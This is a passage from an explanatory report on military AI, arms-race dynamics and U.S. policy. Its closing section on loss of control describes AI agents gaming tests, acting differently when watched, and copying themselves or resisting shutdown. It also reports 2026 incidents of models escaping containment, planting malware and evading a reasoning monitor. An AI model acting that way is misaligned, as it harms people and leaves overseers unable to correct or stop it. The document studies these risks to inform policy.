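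A race to delegate authority to weapons is harder to demonstrate, because one would have to show that each side gives its weapons more freedom in response to the other. Russia has probably gone furthest, with the modem-less V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2025. But Bondar attributes Russia's move toward autonomy to jamming, the loss of GPS signals and heavy losses, so much of the pressure came from a defensive device, the jammer. Ukraine did not prompt the move by letting its own drones choose targets, and companies such as SkyFall still insist that a person confirm each attack.

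Jamming does not have to lead to autonomy, though. Controlling a drone through a fiber-optic cable also defeats jamming, and it leaves the pilot in control until impact. There is little public evidence that either the United States or China has let a weapon choose its own targets because the other did.

### Would restraint slow the race?

Critics of fielding argue that each new weapon gives rivals a reason to delegate more to machines and makes the technology easier for others to get. The second claim has good evidence. Bondar's study covers 705 AI-related components found in Russian drones, such as processors, memory and sensors, most of which were ordinary commercial electronics. American companies made 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors, while China supplied less than 9 percent of the total. Sanctions could not keep these parts from Russia,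 so they are unlikely to keep them from a smaller buyer who needs a few hundred.

Fielding military AI also spreads knowledge of how to build it. The enemy can take apart crashed drones, and Ukraine now lets foreign partners train models on its battlefield images. An armed group could probably copy terminal guidance with open software and a cheap circuit board. Producing drones in large numbers is harder, since even Russia's simple Molniya drone needed government money for mass production. Small attacks by many groups therefore seem more likely in the near future than swarms.

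Advocates of fielding reply that the race has already begun, so a country that held back would only fall behind. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". Their argument is convincing for terminal guidance, which both armies in Ukraine already have. Any government can study that war, and China would still have good reason to adopt the technology if the United States gave it up.

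The argument is weaker for weapons that choose their own targets. The best defense against an enemy's autonomous drone may be a net or an interceptor that a person controls, so a government can respond without copying the drone. Forgoing autonomy would be a greater disadvantage where a human decision takes too long, as in missile defense. A country could therefore field guided drones and automatic defenses widely but still require a person to choose the target of an attack. Its drones would be somewhat less effective under heavy jamming, but how much less is uncertain because nobody has published a reliable comparison of the V2U with drones whose operators choose the target.

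Believing in a race can also do harm even if the belief is wrong. Scharre worries that armed forces will skip tests to field AI first, and he cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft as an example of the danger of haste. Crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Nineteen of them died in a crash caused by an aerodynamic problem for which the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests. The program's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. That deadline came from the budget rather than a rival, and fear of China would add to the pressure to rush.

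### Counting weapons and inspecting software

Because weapons are physical objects, an arms race in autonomous weapons might be easier to limit than a race to AGI, but mainly for weapons that are easy to count. Cold War treaties worked partly because satellites could photograph missile silos and inspectors could check what was in them. Large drone boats could be counted in the same way. Small drones are much harder to count, since workshops can make them almost anywhere and a warehouse can hide thousands.

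Even an accurate count would not reveal how autonomous the weapons are. Suppose two navies agree to limit themselves to 500 armed boats each and to require human approval for every shot. Either navy would need months or years to build more boats, but it could remove the approval requirement from all 500 overnight with a software update, and the boats would look the same afterward.

Fujimoto and Benz see little prospect of a technical solution soon. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internals to work out what it is doing, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Negotiation is also slower than AI development, so the technology may have changed by the time diplomats finish. Fujimoto and Benz see confidence-building measures, which promote openness without setting limits, as a more realistic first step.

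Hardware can provide some evidence, as the missing modems in the V2U did, but finding a modem proves much less because the operator may never have used it. Inspectors could therefore catch some violations but could not confirm that a country was complying. A rule that every armed drone must carry a working link would also be hard to follow in a war, because jamming makes the link useless when it is needed.

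The hardware behind a race to AGI is easier to monitor than the hardware behind an autonomous weapons race. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that governing AI depends heavily on physical infrastructure such as chips and data centers. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need very large data centers, which are difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips more easily than FPV drones, but they would still struggle to inspect the software and learn what the chips were computing.

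How much a country could gain by cheating may matter more than how easy it is to inspect. A country that secretly made its drones autonomous might win the first battles, but experience in Ukraine suggests its enemy could adapt within weeks or months. If AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, a single successful violation could settle the rivalry permanently. Governments would then want much stronger proof of compliance before agreeing to limits on AGI than to limits on drones, even though the data centers are easier to find.

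## Rules for responsible military use and whether they hold

Governments also limit military AI without using inspectors, by giving orders to their own armed forces and making promises to other countries. In 2026 a company that sold AI to the Pentagon tried to set limits as well. Outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone follows these rules.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander might meet the standard by sending a drone to hunt tanks in one valley for one hour, after checking that civilians were unlikely to be there.

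If the Army wants to develop such a drone, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. They check that the design would keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the drone cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get input from its operator. Without a radio link, it can only break off. They also look for a testing plan, an account of the risk to bystanders and a preliminary legal review.

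The Army needs a second approval before fielding the drone, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. By then the Army must have test results from realistic conditions, adequate training for operators and a full legal review. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, because the lowest-risk weapon would be one that never fired.

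Many weapons need no senior review. The table applies the directive's exemptions to systems like those in earlier sections.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | The pilot selects the target |
| Ship's automatic defense against missiles, supervised by the crew | No | It protects a crewed vessel from a sudden or massed attack |
| Supervised drone boat that fires on enemy drone boats to defend itself | Probably not | A separate exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vessels |
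| Drone that picks its own tank to attack | Yes, twice | No exemption applies |
| Maven | No | It is not a weapon system |

The exemption for drone boats is worrying because boats that return fire autonomously could start a flash war. The boats would still need ordinary testing and legal review, but the officials best placed to think about escalation might never examine them. The exemption is much easier to defend for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles.

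The directive also does not cover Maven, which is a larger gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Otherwise, software can shape thousands of strikes without the review that a single new drone would need. But it is hard to decide where the chain begins, since a program that summarizes intelligence reports also influences which targets are chosen. The directive exempts cyber weapons too, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

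The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

Software updates could weaken the rule even without a waiver. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Managers who update a weapon's software every month will be tempted to call each change minor, even if a year of changes makes the weapon substantially different from the one approved.

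### The 2026 rewrite and the Senate's bill

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it annually after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also orders faster AI adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". The update was still pending in late July, when Tan wrote about it for Just Security, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

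The memorandum replaced a Biden administration policy on AI in national security. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. "Removing guardrails" overstates what the memorandum does overall, because it also requires AI to be reliable and controllable and calls for rigorous testing. But it leaves the details to later guidance, some of it classified.

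Even officials can describe the current rule inaccurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. Officials who think the directive already requires a human in the loop may see no need to add that requirement.

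The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the review process into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A president can rewrite a directive alone, but would need Congress to change these provisions if they became law. The draft also tries to make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that systems let people supervise them and stop an engagement, and that they keep records of how they selected targets. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

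The repository may be the most useful part, because near misses are much more common than disasters. An armed force that recorded every time a crew nearly fired on a friendly aircraft could spot a faulty classifier before it killed anyone. The supervision requirement is harder to apply, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone with terminal guidance once jamming has cut its link. Taken literally, the requirement might rule out some of the most useful weapons in Ukraine, unless choosing the target beforehand counts as supervision.

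The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to select nuclear targets. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its aim is not to stop autonomous weapons. It makes the independent testing office responsible for checking them, but that office lost more than half its staff in 2025, and the Pentagon now proposes to cut its budget by two-thirds. In the fall, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act.

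### Promises between governments

The State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. It lists voluntary practices that resemble American policy. Under one provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

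The declaration has no inspectors or penalties. It could still help a small defense ministry write its first AI policy by giving it a text to borrow from that other countries accept. It does much less to restrain the rivalry between the United States and China, because China has not endorsed it.

A series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, tried to bring in more countries. Reuters reported that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a modest "call to action" at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 endorsed a more specific "blueprint", but China refused. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to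 a prisoner's dilemma, because governments do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain unrestricted.

These texts were not legally binding, yet the two leading military powers refused to sign them, which is a bad sign for any stricter agreement.

The United Nations talks in Geneva aim for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN had hoped to reach by 2026. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban, but the forum acts by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

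On November 21, 2026, governments gave experts two years to draft international rules but left open whether these would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts can work from earlier drafts, including a provisional text from May 2025 with an instruction that states take measures against automation bias.

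The three largest military powers want different things:

- **The United States** opposes a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automatic targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Before the November decision, it had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.
- **Russia** has also resisted binding rules. It has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, so a ban would cost it a weapon it already uses.
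- **China** has supported banning some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper for the talks it defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly. They would have to be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

A binding treaty that used China's definition would restrict almost nothing, because few generals would want a weapon with every feature it lists. Even the V2U might fall outside it if the drone's software does not learn during a mission. A voluntary code that covered drones choosing their own targets could matter more, provided some armed forces followed it. How the drafters define these weapons may therefore affect the outcome more than whether the rules are legally binding.

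A government could also publish how it reviews autonomous weapons without revealing how they work. Fujimoto and Benz recommend this kind of confidence-building measure, and any of the three powers could take it without a treaty.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set rules by prohibiting certain uses of its product as a condition of sale. In 2026, Anthropic tested how far this works with the Pentagon.

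Hegseth's January strategy required AI companies to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them, and Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to accept a stricter rule than its own.

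Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had serious arguments. The Pentagon did not want a private company to decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out, or to withdraw a tool that soldiers were relying on. Voters cannot remove a supplier's chief executive as they can a president. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and its engineers were in a good position to know. Arms makers may give similar warnings, for example that a shell is unsafe above a certain temperature, but they do not usually decide how the army uses its weapons.

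On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defense contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. The Arms Control Association calls such coercion of a prominent American technology company unprecedented. These measures went much further than ending a contract, because Anthropic could also lose customers who had nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

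The war with Iran began the next day, and the armed forces reportedly still used Claude in the first attacks. This illustrates the Pentagon's fear of depending on a supplier it could not command. It also shows how little the disputed limits covered. Anthropic objected to weapons that choose their own targets, but most known uses of military AI in that war involved software that recommends targets for people to approve, which Anthropic had not objected to.

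Anthropic sued, and the first two rulings differed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both rulings concerned what should happen while the cases continued, so neither settled whether the government had acted legally. They also did not decide whether a company may limit military use of its products. A supplier can refuse to sign a contract, and the dispute was about how the government may punish it for refusing.

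The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into policy for every national security agency. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that still needs such a company can grant a waiver for up to one year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

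The ban on unapproved changes can delay safety fixes. If a supplier found that its latest update made a model misread map coordinates, it would need permission before withdrawing the update. A sensible official would give permission at once, but might be slow to respond at night during an offensive. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on emergency procedures for serious faults.

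A supplier has only a few ways to enforce a limit on how its model is used. It can write the limit into a contract, but then it must find out about violations, and Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the model might also refuse legitimate ones, and officials could regard refusals as a way of preventing use. Finally, it can keep the power to switch the model off, but the memorandum is meant to remove that power.

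Competition among suppliers weakens all three. The government had both Claude and Grok in Maven, and it put models from Google and OpenAI on GenAI.mil. One company's refusal can delay a use of AI or make it more expensive, but it cannot prevent that use while a rival with a similar model accepts the government's terms. Anthropic kept the limits on its own product but failed to make them apply to the Pentagon's use of other models. That would require the other leading suppliers to insist on the same terms or Congress to put them into law.

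### Have any of the rules changed what happened?

The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that senior officials have reviewed under Directive 3000.09, with the number they refused or sent back. Such a list would be the best evidence of whether the directive holds. A spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

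Even a public list would be hard to interpret. If it showed no refusals, officials might be approving weapons without real scrutiny, or the review might have discouraged engineers from proposing bad ones. Tan, writing in Just Security, knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The directive may be part of the reason, but American forces have also had less need for such weapons than the armies in Ukraine, where jamming is constant. A secret deployment would also be missing from the public record.

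The Iran war provides better evidence about a different kind of rule, ordinary instructions to check facts. Officials were in a hurry, and the existing checks on outdated intelligence did not stop the strike on the school in Minab. Directive 3000.09 would have made no difference, because people selected the target and the directive does not cover Maven.

Someone also has to enforce such instructions. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study strikes that had gone wrong and advise commanders. In 2025, under Hegseth, it moved to shut this work down, although Congress had written the center into law. Nobody can say whether a full staff would have noticed the school in Minab, but looking for such sites would have been their main job, unlike that of officers under pressure to produce targets.

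This case gives little hope that written policy can make fast adoption safe. The government weakened its rules on civilian harm without repealing them, by removing the people who carried them out, as it did with weapons testing. The one clear sign that rules can have an effect came after the disaster, when Central Command tightened its procedures for verifying targets.

### Do safeguards slow adoption?

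Plumb and Horowitz think the choice between rapid adoption and responsible use is a "false dichotomy". They argue that the Pentagon often delays wider use of AI because people worry about how the military will use it, and that these people misunderstand the safeguards that already exist. An officer who might otherwise leave a new system switched off has a reason to use it after learning that it has passed demanding tests.

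The 2023 revision of the directive supports part of their case. It grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported that it added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The additions included a flowchart and a working group to help officials through a review process that had been so vague that few knew how to follow it. Developers can plan for a review when its steps are clear. Horowitz directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, so he is defending his own work, but outside experts also saw the revision as a help rather than an obstacle.

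Some users' behavior also fits the argument about trust. Maven operators switched off algorithms when their accuracy dropped, and West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested. But no study has compared how quickly units adopt reviewed and unreviewed systems. Labeling a system as tested could also speed up adoption without making anyone safer if the testing was poor.

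Safeguards also take time. Months of security testing delayed ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Suppose a review takes three months, and a serious fault discovered after fielding would put the system out of use for a year. Counting only time in service, the review is worthwhile if it has more than a 25 percent chance of catching such a fault. A three-month review would never save time for a cheap drone whose makers can correct a fault in two weeks.

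That calculation leaves out the people the fault might kill. Advocates of speed often have the drone in mind, while their critics think of a missile battery that might shoot down an airliner, which may be why the two camps misunderstand each other. Abou-Elias and Hartung object that the January strategy compresses the usual checks across the whole department. They are right on this point, because a waiver that makes sense for a $500 drone could be reckless for a missile battery.

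Caution can also be defended on military grounds, apart from saving civilians. In a June letter about the rewrite of the directive, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would protect American troops from friendly fire. He warned that a serious incident could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. For example, a few altered radio signals near a base in Japan might do more damage to American plans for defending Taiwan than destroying the drones parked there. Gallego gave Hegseth until June 26 to reply.

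## How racing to AGI could lead to loss of control

Reviews, waivers and withdrawn approvals all depend on people being able to take a faulty system out of service. Loss of control means that people can no longer do this. No AI system has caused this yet, so the warning about a race to AGI rests on an argument with several steps. The last step is a prediction, though there is good evidence for the early ones.

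### From a missed fault to a system nobody can stop

Suppose an American company trains an AI agent to repair software. Engineers can't judge every repair, so the training process rewards the agent whenever the program passes a set of automated tests. The agent learns that it can sometimes make the program pass by altering the tests. The company wanted working software but rewarded passing tests, so an agent that cheats successfully earns more reward than one that attempts an honest repair and fails.

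If a Chinese rival is two months behind, engineers who catch an AI agent cheating may block that one method and carry on, whereas with six months to spare they might work out why it cheats. The next agent is more capable, and the ways it still cheats are the ones the engineers' checks miss. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, so the agent may also behave better during tests than afterward.

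The company then puts the agent to work on AI research, including code for its own successor. Research speeds up, engineers read a smaller share of the work, and the agent gets access to more computers. If the agent has picked up a goal its makers did not intend, it has a reason to hide its activity, copy itself elsewhere or persuade somebody to leave it running, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal. It could do this without being conscious or hostile. By the time the company understands the problem, copies may be running on machines it cannot reach.

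Researchers have often seen models exploit flaws in their training rewards, and METR has found that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. But nobody has seen a system escape permanently and resist every attempt to stop it.

These steps could happen without a race between countries, but a race makes them more likely by leaving less time to prevent them. Advocates of racing argue that safety research needs more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. AI assistants could make up the difference by doing twelve months of safety work in six, but a company in a race has a strong reason to use them to build the next model instead. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the company will stop when the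 tests show that it is.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

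A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The half of races it would have won anyway are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team is better off cutting safety, and the same is true of the other team. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

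In general, teams without information choose a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would be if both took full precautions.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
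|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk, and, surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance, and a leader that sees a close rival has to gamble to stay ahead. This goes against Kreps's suggestion that a more open race would be safer. However, the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, and inspections that reassured each side about the other's precautions might have a different effect.

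If skill matters enough to winning, it can outweigh these other factors. When µ is 2 instead of 1, two completely hostile teams with no information take full precautions because they gain too little by cutting corners. When µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can even lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

The model is best used to see which changes make a race more or less dangerous, and its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster and that complete safety is possible, which may both be false. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can pause, negotiate or learn from a near miss. The model also assumes that all the teams dislike one another equally and that no government punishes carelessness.

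### Can the leader afford caution?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control of AGI was a reason to race. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and put extra work into safety. He wanted the lead to be as large as possible because a country that was barely ahead could not slow down.

The race model partly supports him. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, reducing the lead from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the safety level from 0.8 to 0.1. Two teams are a third of a point apart on average, so their risk of disaster is 67 percent.

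Aschenbrenner's reply therefore holds only for a country with a large lead, and the current race looks close. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The gap between unreleased models may be larger than tests of public ones show, but that would do little to reassure an American official who did not know how far China had got.

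The model also assigns teams their capabilities by chance, so a lead doesn't require neglecting safety. A country that got ahead by neglecting safety would have to use some of its lead to catch up on that work. It would also have to recognize when to slow down, probably while its own developers were insisting that China was about to overtake them. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government that cares about controlling superintelligence, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

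### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the premises behind a race are also reasons to avoid one. They discuss superintelligence, where the case for racing is clearest. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' assumptions that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival.

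If China's leaders believed that an American project was about to give the United States such an advantage, they would have good reason to steal the technology or attack the data centers. Better security would make an attack more tempting because theft would be harder. The advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap would leave the least time to find out whether methods of control still work, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat every army. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to dominate their own country.

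Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, so each prefers restraint as long as the other holds back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table swaps the last two, which contradicts the text.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 1 + *p* for racing. Restraint is therefore better even if a country trusts its rival very little, as long as *p* is above one in nine.

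In another example from the same paper, however, building superintelligence is the smaller risk, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. In this example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers those two outcomes equally bad. Given the 10 percent risk of losing control, the United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint before holding back.

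Adding the danger of war can reverse this result. If building superintelligence also carried a 15 percent chance of provoking a catastrophic war, the total risk of building would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on how large the risks are, which the paper does not estimate. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is, yet calls it highly likely a page later. Its argument shows only that loss of control is more likely if the advantage is decisive.

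Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This has become harder to believe, because the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their general-purpose models to both the public and the Pentagon.

### Three risks of different strength

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three dangers of racing: being overtaken, war and loss of control. The danger of being overtaken is the weakest objection to racing, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too. It counts against racing mainly if American racing would push China to try harder. Rendall and colleagues think it might, because China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence.

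A race to AGI may not lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers would be an extreme response to a project that looks harmless. But a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Loss of control is the strongest of the three objections, partly because the least careful developer could cause it for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of building an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent. But several of those developers could be American companies competing for customers, and an agreement between the United States and China not to race wouldn't end that competition unless it also restrained the companies.

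Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share what they learn about AI safety with their rivals, which requires no agreement. Each government has a reason to do this because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

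### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

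Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described their surroundings as simulated. The fuller assessment found that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

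Pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. One type of monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated, though other monitors would have caught the attack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

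The models acted recklessly in pursuing an assigned task, which falls well short of trying to take over. They had been told to break into something as part of the exercises, and they were running without the safeguards used in released versions. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid their actions, worked together or had goals of their own. METR was to investigate the incidents independently.

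OpenAI also reported in July that it had paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). During other tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

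On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted environment. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

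The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't always prevent caution, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, since stopping for 11 days sacrifices little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's policy paper calls for laboratories to act together and for governments to change their incentives. The same difficulty would follow from the race model, because a team that takes more precautions alone is more likely to lose.

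By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. These measures improve control over a model on the company's computers, but they would not stop a copy that had already left them. OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety evidence in aviation or nuclear power remains an aspiration.

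Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a model that recognizes a test may cheat more outside it, and even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks. Reducing cheating in one company's models also doesn't make its rivals' models safer.

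### How likely experts think it is

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI could take over, partly because training rewards systems for measured success rather than for being helpful. The incidents of 2026 fit his description of this flaw, but a takeover would also require much more capable systems and a failure to stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have voiced concern about AGI. Many experts signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though it didn't estimate how likely extinction was.

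The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, published months before the break-ins, was less alarming. Written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It also found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it, though they were improving in relevant ways.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might fail to get it, so this is not an estimate of the chance of takeover. Overall, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers now expect that much sooner.

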